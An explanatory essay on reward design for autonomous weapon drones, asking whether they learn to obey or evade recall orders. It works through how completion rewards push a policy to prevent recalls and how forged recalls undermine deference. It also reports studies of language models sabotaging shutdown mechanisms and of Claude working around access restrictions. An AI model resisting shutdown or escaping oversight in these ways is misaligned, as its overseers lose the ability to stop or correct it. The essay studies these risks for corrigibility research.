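# Rewarding a weapon agent for the commander's intended end state instead of task completion

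## Orders, purposes, rewards and recalls

A weapon agent is software that chooses a weapon's actions, such as where a drone flies and whether it strikes. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. The agent earns a completion reward by finishing the task in its orders, whereas an end-state reward depends on whether the outcome served the commander's reason for giving the task. The choice between them matters most when someone issues a recall, which is an order to abandon a task already under way. Under a completion reward, obeying a recall can only lower the agent's score. Under an end-state reward, the recall can be evidence that the reason for the task no longer exists, and stopping can then score higher than continuing.

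Nobody has publicly described a fielded weapon trained on an end-state reward. The arguments for and against one come from military doctrine, decision theory, combat simulations and experiments on other kinds of AI agent, so applying any of them to weapons is an inference.

### The bridge

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target, to destroy a bridge. An enemy armoured column is driving towards the bridge, and the commander wants to keep it from crossing before dawn. While the weapon is in the air, the column may turn back. If it does, there is no longer a reason to destroy the bridge, and the commander's own forces will need to cross it. Headquarters may or may not learn of this in time to send a recall. It may also send a recall by mistake while the column is still on its way.

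| | Column still coming (purpose holds) | Column has turned back (purpose has lapsed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a recall arrives | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Worth of a strike | +10 | −50 |
| Worth of stopping | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any exercise or war. Different numbers would give different answers. The first row is the agent's estimate when it could strike, before it considers whether a recall has arrived. The example assumes that strikes always succeed, so any decision to strike brings down the bridge.

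Leaving the bridge alone scores zero even when it lets a column of tanks cross the river, which is plainly bad for the commander. The zero is a baseline, and the worth of a strike is how much better or worse off it leaves the commander than no strike would. The scenario leaves out civilians, the law of armed conflict and the price of the drone, all of which would weigh heavily in a real decision.

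### Task, purpose and end state

The task is the action an order assigns, in this case destroying the bridge. The purpose is the reason for the task, which is to keep the column from crossing. Under *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, a commander giving a task states who, what, when, where and why, with particular emphasis on the why. The mission statement in *Marine Corps Planning Process (MCPP)*, a commercial handbook from The Lightning Press, also consists of a task and a purpose.

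An end state is broader than a task or its purpose. The U.S. Army defines it as the set of conditions the commander wants to hold when the operation is over, and suggests describing it in terms of how friendly forces stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. For a strike on a bridge in the path of an enemy armoured column, the end state might be that at dawn no enemy armour is across the river and the friendly brigade can advance if the way is clear. Destroying the bridge helps achieve this while the column is approaching, but once the column has turned back, it only deprives the brigade of the bridge it needs to advance.

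Commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and end state. When the plan no longer fits, it lets subordinates produce the result the commander wanted without waiting for new orders. It also sets the limits of their initiative. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels of command down to remember it easily, and anything longer than a short paragraph is probably too long. The Army takes this definition from the American services' joint doctrine and uses the same publication to implement NATO's standardization agreement 2199, on the command and control of allied land forces.

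In the Army's account, the purpose in a statement of intent is supposed to go beyond the why of the mission statement and give the broader reason, which connects the unit's operation to the plans of the commander above. The mission statement at the bridge would give only the near reason, to stop the column. By that reason alone, a strike after the column has left only wastes a drone. The broader reason is that the brigade means to advance over that bridge, which is why a late strike scores −50, the largest number in the table. An agent or a lieutenant who knew only the near reason would badly underrate the harm of striking late.

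The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* describes the purpose as the enduring part of a mission, which continues to guide action while the tasks may change as the situation develops. This does not quite fit a scenario in which the purpose "lapses". The link between the strike and anything the commander still wants is what lapses at the bridge. The column has turned back, so the immediate purpose has already been met without a strike, and the broader purpose endures and is now a reason not to strike.

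General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, makes a related point about whole campaigns in the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026). He writes that "tactical success alone is not enough" and that the Army must turn it into advantage at the next level up. Destroying a bridge on time is a tactical success, but its usefulness depends on how it affects the column.

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and needed authority to act on what they saw. This led to *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, in which a commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the means and a time limit, and left the plan to the subordinate. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, promoted the method, arguing that no plan could be relied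 on for long after the first clash with the enemy's main force. The German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

American commanders had worked in a similar way without the name. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant ordered William T. Sherman to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and break it up, and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". In his reply, which the U.S. Army reprints as a model, Sherman accepted the task and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his army against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The Army's excerpt of Grant's letter does not state this purpose. Sherman took it from Grant's wider plan, and could use it to decide what to do in situations the letter did not cover.

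The Army's field regulations of 1905 said that when an order takes a long time to arrive and the situation may change on the way, the commander should avoid detailed instructions, stress the object and leave the means open. The same reasoning applies well to a drone behind enemy lines. Radio has shortened the delay since 1905, but jamming can bring it back.

All this doctrine, however, concerns people. The U.S. Army says the approach depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which take time and common experience to build. It describes war as a human endeavour that calculations cannot precisely control. It also recommends that commanders deliver their intent face to face so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. A weapon agent in flight has had no such conversation. Doctrine therefore describes well what a commander wants from a subordinate, but it provides no evidence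 that training can produce this in software.

### Reward, policy and training

At each moment, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, which for the drone might include its position, camera images, the time and any messages from headquarters. It then takes an action, such as circling again, diving on the bridge or breaking off. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In most modern systems it is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and it often outputs a probability for each possible action.

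Training takes place largely in simulation, because it requires far more runs than could be carried out on real targets. One simulated run from launch to finish is called an episode. At the start of each episode, the simulator sets the facts at random, including whether the column will turn back and whether a recall will go out. The policy, which at first acts more or less at random, chooses actions until the episode ends. Code called the reward function then returns a score. The learning algorithm compares this score with a predicted one and adjusts the network so that actions that led to a better score than predicted become slightly more probable, and actions that led to a worse one slightly less. Over many episodes, the policy comes to favour behaviour that has scored well.

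In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Each r is the reward at one step of an episode, T is the last step, and E is the average over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. Many systems also give later rewards less weight, but this makes little difference to a single decision to strike.

In the bridge example, the whole reward comes at the end of the episode, so J is the average final score. With the table's values as rewards, a policy that always strikes, whatever messages arrive, has J = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and a policy that always breaks off has J = 0. If those were the only two policies, training would settle on always striking, even though this destroys a bridge the brigade needs in one episode out of ten. But a policy can also act differently depending on whether a recall arrives.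 Whether training produces such a policy depends on whether acting differently raises the score.

The reward function matters so much for recalls because a policy trained only in the simulator receives a recall as one more input, like an altimeter reading. Unlike a recruit, who comes to basic training with some notion of rank and disobedience, the policy has only whatever response to the message scored well in training. An agent built on a language model would already have learned about orders and obedience from human writing. Developers can avoid the problem by wiring the recall straight to the flight controls, bypassing the policy. In the bridge scenario, the recall goes to the policy, and the policy's output controls the weapon.

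The reward function normally stays with the developers. A deployed weapon agent runs the finished policy and receives no scores in flight, so the common phrase that an agent "seeks reward" is shorthand for saying that its policy behaves in ways that past scores reinforced. If those scores came from the wrong measure, the resulting behavior remains after scoring stops.

A completion reward for the bridge is easy to write because the code only has to check whether the bridge is down. An end-state reward also has to account for where the column went. The simulator has that fact because it sampled it at the start of the episode, but the policy has to choose from what the drone observes, so its score may depend on something it could not see at the time. Over many such episodes, a policy can learn to treat a message as evidence of something it cannot observe directly. Real commanders do not provide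 a table of values, however, and turning a paragraph of intent into a scoring rule is a separate problem.

### Software that takes in a commander's intent

The Pentagon is already paying for machines that start from intent, although at a different point in the process. On 13 January 2026 it opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards, announced in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, which is the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues an earlier effort to buy drones by the thousand. They want an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, asked for a system that takes "plain language that expresses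 desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

The Pentagon wants drone swarms because commanders cannot spare a soldier to fly each drone, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. Earlier Navy trials had steered groups of vehicles only through simple or choreographed manoeuvres, one of them with about a dozen boats. The new contest is a series of quick sprints, and a company that fails to complete one drops out. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the later phases include finding targets and eventually engaging them.

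On 19 November 2026 the department reported that it had advanced the programme, which it said lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The report, published as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), contains no winners' names or test scores. The department will publish results after the contest ends, so the public cannot yet judge how faithfully any entry conveys a commander's meaning.

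Translating intent into commands differs from training on intent. An orchestrator produces instructions for the vehicles when the commander speaks, while a reward is used months earlier, in the simulator, to train the policy that will carry out those instructions. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* expects the orchestrator to resemble a large language model that converts loose speech into structured tasks, because robots need precise and unambiguous ones. OpenAI's part in two of the competing teams would be limited to translating voice commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm or in targeting, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Neither the launch announcement nor the November report mentions a training reward.

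Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the Pentagon's guidance to companies. One arranges five craft in a formation. Another tells them to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second is fairly sophisticated because it includes a condition under which it stops applying, but the commander has foreseen that condition and spelled it out. Neither order states a purpose that could cover a case the commander did not foresee.

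The same guidance requires the software to work when the link to the operator is intermittent, and to show the operator accurately what the link allows, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the bridge example, this applies when the column has turned back but the recall never gets through.

Suppose an orchestrator works perfectly. The commander says to keep the column from crossing before dawn, and the software sends the drone a command to destroy the bridge. The command leaves out the commander's reason. If the developers trained the weapon agent on a completion reward, it will treat a later recall the same way it would if the commander had typed the command by hand.

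## How a reward for completing the task treats a recall

Suppose the completion reward is 1 if the bridge is down at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. A recall arrives while the drone is circling. The episode scores 0 if the policy breaks off and 1 if it ignores the recall and destroys the bridge. These scores don't depend on why headquarters sent the recall, or on whether the column has turned back or is ten minutes from the river.

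Training then reduces any tendency to obey. Suppose that partway through training the policy breaks off after half of the recalls, so the learning algorithm predicts a score of 0.5 after a recall. Every strike then scores higher than predicted and every break-off scores lower, which pushes the policy towards striking until it almost always does. By then the recall doesn't change what the drone does, and an observer would have trouble telling whether the drone was trained this way or has a broken receiver.

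### The price of a recall

With the numbers in the bridge table, a recall arrives in 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.113 of all episodes. A policy that obeys every recall averages a reward of 1 − 0.113 = 0.887, while one that ignores every recall averages 1. Most of the 0.113 comes from episodes in which the column has turned back (0.095), and the rest comes from recalls that headquarters sends by mistake (0.018). The commander would be sorry about the mistaken recalls and very glad of the others, but the completion reward deducts a full point for obeying either kind.

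If developers wire the recall straight to the flight controls, the average score falls to 0.887 whatever the policy does with the message. The policy can then raise its score only by making recalls rarer or less effective. A step that prevents all recalls raises the average score if the step itself reduces the score by less than 0.113.

Such a step need not look like sabotage. The drone's orders might let it circle for an hour before it strikes. If it dived on arrival instead, no recall could reach it in time, but it would miss one time in twenty because it had less time to line up. Diving early would give an average reward of 0.95, which is higher than 0.887, so training would favour it. Someone reviewing the flight would see a prompt strike and no sign of disobedience.

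The obvious fix is to penalize a strike after a recall. If the penalty is 2 points, the strike scores 1 − 2 = −1 and breaking off scores 0, so the policy learns to break off. But an obedient policy still averages 0.887, so it would gain as much as before by preventing recalls. Developers can partly fix this by having the simulator apply the penalty whenever headquarters has sent a recall, whether or not the drone received it. A policy that cut itself off from the radio and always struck would then average 1 − 2 × 0.113 = 0.774, which is worse than obeying. The early dive would still score higher than obeying, because it happens before headquarters sends anything.

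Developers could also reward the agent for obeying. If breaking off after a recall scores 1, the same as destroying the bridge, and the penalty stays in place, the policy learns to obey and gains nothing by preventing recalls. But the reward has to match what the agent would have scored by carrying on, and outside a toy example that figure changes with fuel, weather and distance. The agent gains by preventing recalls if the reward is too low, and by provoking them if it is too high. Even with an exact match, the agent scores no better with a working radio than with a dead one, so if climbing to regain a lost signal lowers its score even slightly, the policy will learn not to climb.

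### From incentive to behaviour

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, made this problem famous in 2023 with a story he told at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. In it, an AI-powered drone killed its operator in a simulation, so the trainers took points off for killing the operator. DefenseScoop quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone then began destroying the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

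None of this happened, even in simulation. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a notice to its website on 2 June stating that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. In a statement that Gizmodo reprinted, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

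The bridge arithmetic supports Hamilton's point about the incentive. The trainers in the story penalize one way of getting round the operator, but the drone can still gain points by getting round the operator another way. Whether a real policy would learn to do this depends on its training.

If no training episode contains a recall, the learning algorithm never adjusts the network's response to one. The drone's response to its first recall then depends on accidents, such as the network's random starting values and whether the message resembles some other input. The drone would probably carry on, since everything else it observes looks like an ordinary approach, but developers would have to test this to know. It would not have learned to prevent recalls, because it never encountered one in training.

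An agent may also encounter recalls in training that it cannot affect. A simple simulator might issue a recall with a fixed probability, whatever the drone does. If the recall also goes straight to the flight controls, the agent loses its 0.113 and cannot recover it by changing its behaviour.

Even when a preventive step exists, the policy has to find it by trial and error before a good score can reinforce it. An agent that starts by acting at random can easily discover diving early, but is much less likely to discover a long sequence of unusual actions that pays off only at the end. An agent built on a language model might find such a sequence sooner because of what it already knows from human writing.

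These gaps between incentive and behaviour give some protection, but developers are likely to close them while pursuing other aims. For example, a team that wants its drone to cope with jamming will add a realistic radio link to the simulator. The agent's flight path then affects whether messages get through. Under a completion reward, episodes score higher if the link fails during a recall, so the policy can learn to fly where recalls won't reach it.

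### What combat simulations have rewarded

Several groups have published the rewards they used to train agents in combat simulations. These agents command simulated units or help plan missions. None flies a real weapon, but their rewards are a fair guide to what military researchers choose to score.

*First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola et al., 2021) describes an "artificial commander" that the Army Research Laboratory trained in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In its scenario, Tiger Claw, a Blue task force has to cross a dry riverbed, destroy a Red force and seize an objective so that the division's main attack can pass to the east. Letting the main attack pass is the purpose, in the Army's sense of the word, but the reward has no term for it.

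The laboratory also built Tiger Claw in OpSim, a military planning simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports results from both versions. The newest published reward comes from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village. The work was part of a planning tool for junior leaders.

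| | StarCraft II commander | OpSim commander | AGAMOTTO squad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy losses | +10 per unit destroyed | +0.5 damaged, +1 destroyed | +0.45 per soldier, +5 for the whole squad |
| Own losses | −10 per unit destroyed | −0.5 damaged, −1 destroyed | −0.50 per soldier, −5 for the whole squad |
| Movement | +10 for crossing the riverbed | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal, at every step | +0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy |
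| Pulling back | −10 for retreating | the distance charge grows | −0.0008 for each decision that takes it farther away |
| Recalls | none | none | none |

All of these rewards lower the agent's score for pulling back. If someone had added an order to withdraw, a Blue force that obeyed it after crossing the riverbed would have lost the 10 points it had just earned, along with any it might have earned by fighting on. This StarCraft II penalty appears in the text of the laboratory's report but not in its summary table of rewards. The OpSim commander could halt and move backward, so it could have obeyed such an order, but the reward would have kept penalizing it at every step for its distance from the goal.

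None of these agents could have received a recall. The StarCraft II commander received map images and game statistics. The OpSim commander received 17 features, including its ammunition, fuel and distance to the goal. The AGAMOTTO squad observed only its own position and the expected position of its objective. The studies are therefore no evidence that trained agents resist recalls, but they show that researchers have been writing rewards that would penalise obeying a recall if one were added.

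The agents fought well by these measures in the laboratory's experiments. After 8,000 simulated battles, the StarCraft II commander scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer Blue units, although the human played only ten battles. Goecks and colleagues found that, compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, the trained commander in OpSim cut average Blue losses from about 4 to 0.4 and raised Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4.

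One early agent also found a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The researchers warn that such tricks often come to light only when someone studies the trained policy closely. This flaw had nothing to do with recalls, but if a simulator contained an easy way to make recalls fail, an agent could find it in the same way, and the developers might not notice during training.

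AGAMOTTO did less well. With its standard settings, the squad averaged 7.75 points per episode in the second half of training and killed no enemies. The best-scoring variant averaged 8.66, also without a kill. Another variant, in which Corbett removed the points for individual casualties, averaged one enemy kill per episode but scored only 2.04. Corbett thinks training settled too early on a locally good route. The reward was meant to encourage completing the task, but its terms suggest that most of the points came from moving closer to the enemy. An episode can last 5,000 decisions, so this movement can earn up to 10 points, twice the 5 for destroying the enemy squad.

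The Army Research Laboratory did plan to incorporate the commander's intent. Narayanan and colleagues wanted to add rewards based on the team goals in Tiger Claw's warning order, the notice that tells units to prepare for an operation. The agent would learn to keep units together as teams and to engage the objective together, in ways a military expert would find reasonable. These goals concern how the force fights. They would stay the same if the division no longer needed to pass east, so they wouldn't have given the agent a reason to stop.

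RAND, an American research institute, had difficulty writing rewards in a study of air missions. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on very simplified attacks against air defences, and the simulated strike aircraft learned to work with jammers and decoys against a missile site. In its summary, RAND lists no reward terms and does not mention recalls, but it warns that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture "risk and intent".

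RAND also points out that air forces have flown few real missions against air defences, and that virtually all of them succeeded. An agent could not learn much about recalls from so small a record, so any it meets in training will probably be there because a designer thought to include them. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a later RAND volume on mission planning, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) caution that people unfamiliar with the field may fail to recognise undesirable behaviour and so be unable to write a suitable reward. They recommend that the Air Force train AI specialists who also understand mission planning, and that operators review the routes such agents propose for uncrewed aircraft.

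### Language models told to shut down

None of these simulations included a recall, so the nearest experiments are on language models. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, giving each a simple task in an environment that also contained a mechanism for shutting the model down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism and went on to complete the task. Some interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to.

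That figure is the top of a wide range. Behaviour varied by model, and it also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is awkward for developers, who would normally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

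Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear priorities explained the behaviour. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so a model that first tried to hand in its finished answers counted as non-compliant. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs by this strict measure. When they warned it in the instructions that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the rate rose to 84%.

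The DeepMind team then rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the instructions added that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, a condition in which a drive to survive should have been most evident. Under the same clarified instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

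A member of the first team replied, agreeing that the models were behaving as if driven to finish the task and saying the team had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive. The two sides still disagree about how much a clearer instruction fixes. The first team had found that an instruction giving shutdown precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model. The DeepMind researchers tried that team's wording in their own setup and found that it worked less well than theirs, though they did not claim that their wording would work in other environments. The first team's member argued that a determined search can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour, whereas the team had come across the resistance on about its second attempt.

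In one of its control experiments, DeepMind went back to the original, less clear instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini and the OpenAI models then complied in every run. The models resisted while there was still a task to finish, as one would predict for an agent rewarded for finishing. Similarly, a recall that arrives after the bridge strike doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the bridge is already down.

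The resemblance does not show that a completion reward caused the behaviour. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is a kind of completion reward, but neither team varied this training to test its effect. The models also received their tasks and shutdown instructions as text. Clearer wording can change what a language model does, but it would not affect a policy trained only in the simulator.

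Agents doing ordinary work also sometimes keep going when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took actions they should not have on outside computer systems. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

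A restriction is like a recall in that respecting it can mean leaving the task undone. But nobody had ordered Claude to abandon its task in these cases. The list of cases also doesn't show what proportion of the time Claude failed to stop at a restriction, because that would require knowing how often it did stop.

Even measured rates may not carry over from tests to real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

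Something similar may have happened in the shutdown experiments. The DeepMind team found that Gemini's written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs, and in 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed an advance warning. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may try to solve it, so rates like the 97% may overstate how often the same models would resist a real order to stop.

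## How a reward for the end state makes a recall informative

Suppose the developers replace the completion reward with the values in the bridge table. The drone can't detect the column, so it can't determine whether a strike would score +10 or −50, but headquarters often knows. A recall is therefore evidence about the agent's score. It provided no such evidence under the completion reward, because the score then depended only on whether the bridge was down.

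### The off-switch game

This reasoning comes from research on the broader problem of how to build a machine that has no reason to prevent people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount U to the human, positive or negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot tries to maximize the human's payoff, which is also its own.

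The robot moves first and has three choices:

- Act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. This yields U, whatever U turns out to be.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A human who chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The robot's comparison comes down to an inequality:

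E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's guesses about U. The left side is the value of waiting, where the human picks the better option in each case before the average is taken. The right side is the best the robot can do alone, when it has to use the average to make one choice for every case. Choosing case by case can't do worse, because the larger of U and 0 is never less than either of them. It does strictly better whenever U might be positive and might be negative.

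Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which make up 40% of cases and have an average value of −20.

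If the robot is surer that Alice will like the hotel, and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better. An agent that is too sure of itself would gain almost nothing from letting a human decide.

The human's choice also has to depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human with a bolt of lightning, which can also switch a robot off. Lightning strikes whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by staying exposed to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies a similar distinction to agents. If an agent is unsure of its true objective, a human's decision to switch it off is evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights". An agent that treats its goal as settled, such as the bridge drone trained on a completion reward, has no such reason to stop.

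The robot in the game is unsure what the human wants, whereas at the bridge the table fixes the commander's wishes and the drone is unsure where the column is. The inequality holds in both cases, since it requires only that U is uncertain and that the human's choice follows the sign of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know a person's wishes exactly but lack one key fact, and so choose a course the person knows to be disastrous.

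The result is weaker when the human makes mistakes or the agent can see things the human can't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent with private information may do best by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational human. The bridge example excludes this case because the drone can't see the column.

### The value of a recall at the bridge

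Imagine 1,000 missions with the numbers in the bridge table. The column is still coming in 900 of them and has turned back in 100. Headquarters sends 18 mistaken recalls in the first group (2% of 900) and 95 justified ones in the second (95% of 100). A drone that receives a recall is therefore on one of 113 missions, and the column is still coming in only 18 of those. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

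P(purpose holds | recall) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.018 / 0.113 ≈ 0.16

Before the recall, a strike was worth 4 on average. After it, a strike is worth about 0.16 × 10 + 0.84 × (−50), or roughly −40. Breaking off is worth 0, so the agent does better by stopping, even though the reward includes no penalty for disobeying or bonus for obeying.

With these values, a strike is worth making only if the probability that the purpose holds is above five in six, or about 0.83. The drone's initial estimate is 0.9, just above that threshold, and a recall lowers the estimate far below it.

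Silence is also evidence about the column. No recall arrives in 887 of the 1,000 missions, and the column is still coming in 882 of those, so a strike after silence is worth about 9.7. But if the drone knows that its radio is dead, silence is no longer evidence, and a strike is worth 4 again.

A policy that strikes unless it receives a recall earns +10 in 882 missions, −50 in the 5 where a needed recall never arrives, and 0 in the rest, for an average of 8.57. A policy that ignores every recall averages 4. A perfect informant would raise the average to 9, so this fallible headquarters provides most of the benefit that any informant could.

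The recall channel is worth 4.57 points to the agent, the difference between 8.57 and 4, and this reverses the incentives that a completion reward creates. Diving early, which hits 95% of the time, was the better choice under the completion reward, but it now averages 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points, less than half of what waiting earns. Climbing to regain a lost signal is now worthwhile if it restores the link in time and reduces the reward by less than 4.57 points. The developers also don't have to work out a compensating reward for each recall.

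I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. Neth explains that an agent that maximises its average score never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it decides, provided it is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions. Revising probabilities exactly is computationally intractable in general, and an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead it.

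While headquarters watches the column for more information, the drone has to circle at the bridge, which burns fuel and exposes it to fire. These losses are subtracted from the 4.57 points. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found that once messages carry any penalty, an agent that is certain of what the human wants never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

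### What the simulator has to contain

A trained policy learns to break off after a recall because strikes after a recall scored about −40 on average in training. It doesn't apply Bayes' rule in flight, and the frequency of events in the simulator takes the place of the agent's beliefs. Changing the reward is therefore not enough, because a carelessly built simulator can undo its effect.

For example, the developers might never let the simulated column turn back. Every strike would then score +10 and every recall would be a mistake, so the policy would learn to ignore recalls, as it would under a completion reward. Or they might send recalls at random in 11.3% of episodes, whatever the column is doing. A strike after a recall would still be worth 4, and obeying would lower the average from 4 to 3.55. Like the lightning in the off-switch game, these recalls carry no information about whether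 to strike. The policy learns to obey only if simulated recalls come from a headquarters that tends to know where the column is.

In an experiment with 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues had a robot estimate a person's preferences from a set of their choices. A version that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the person, while three versions that also tracked the uncertainty in their estimates sometimes did. The researchers liken the single-estimate version to an ordinary neural network and warn against building AI systems that ignore uncertainty. The bridge policy is also an ordinary neural network, but it can learn to stop because its training episodes differ in the one fact it can't observe. If developers reduced that variety to save computing time, the policy would have less reason to defer.

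### Forged and mistaken recalls

Benavoli and colleagues prove, for their version of the game, that a person has no reason to deceive an agent that works entirely for that person's benefit. But an enemy does have a reason to deceive the drone while the enemy column is still driving towards the bridge, because the column's commander would want the drone to break off and a forged recall might make it do so. Once the column has turned back, the enemy may be happy to see the bridge fall and has no reason to forge a recall. Forged recalls would therefore arrive mainly while the strike still serves its purpose.

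In the calculation, forgery raises the chance, originally 0.02, that a recall arrives while the column is still coming. The table below varies only that chance. An agent that ignores every recall averages 4 in every row.

| Chance of a recall while the column is still coming | Chance that the purpose holds after a recall | Worth of a strike after a recall | Average for obeying every recall |
|---|---|---|---|
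| 0.02 | 0.16 | −40.4 | 8.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | −10.7 | 6.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.79 | −2.5 | 5.15 |
| 0.53 | 0.83 | about 0 | about 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | +1.0 | 3.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | +4.0 | 0.20 |

At 0.6, a recall lowers the chance that the purpose holds only from 0.9 to 0.85, which is still above the five-in-six threshold, so the agent strikes. The tipping point is about 0.53. A recall stops this drone only if it is at least 1.8 times as likely to arrive when the column has turned back as when it is still coming.

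The drone tolerates many false recalls because an unwanted strike lowers its reward so much, but Alice's assistant tolerates far fewer. Neth supposes that the assistant hears Alice over a noisy line that sometimes turns "yes" into "no" or "no" into "yes". When the assistant is already 90% sure she wants the hotel, asking her gains only half a point, and that gain disappears if it mishears a little over one answer in a hundred.

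By the commander's measure, the drone is right to ignore recalls at 0.6, since obeying them all would average 3.35. But it also ignores genuine recalls, and the brigade loses its bridge each time it does. The enemy has made the commander unable to stop the drone, even though it hasn't touched the drone.

A deployed policy doesn't revise what it learned about recalls, so its response depends on how much forgery the developers simulated. If they assumed a forgery rate of 0.02 and the enemy manages 0.6, the drone keeps obeying and the column usually crosses. If they prepared for the worst case by assuming 0.6 and nobody forges anything, the drone ignores its own headquarters, which is nearly always right, and averages 4 when it could have averaged 8.57.

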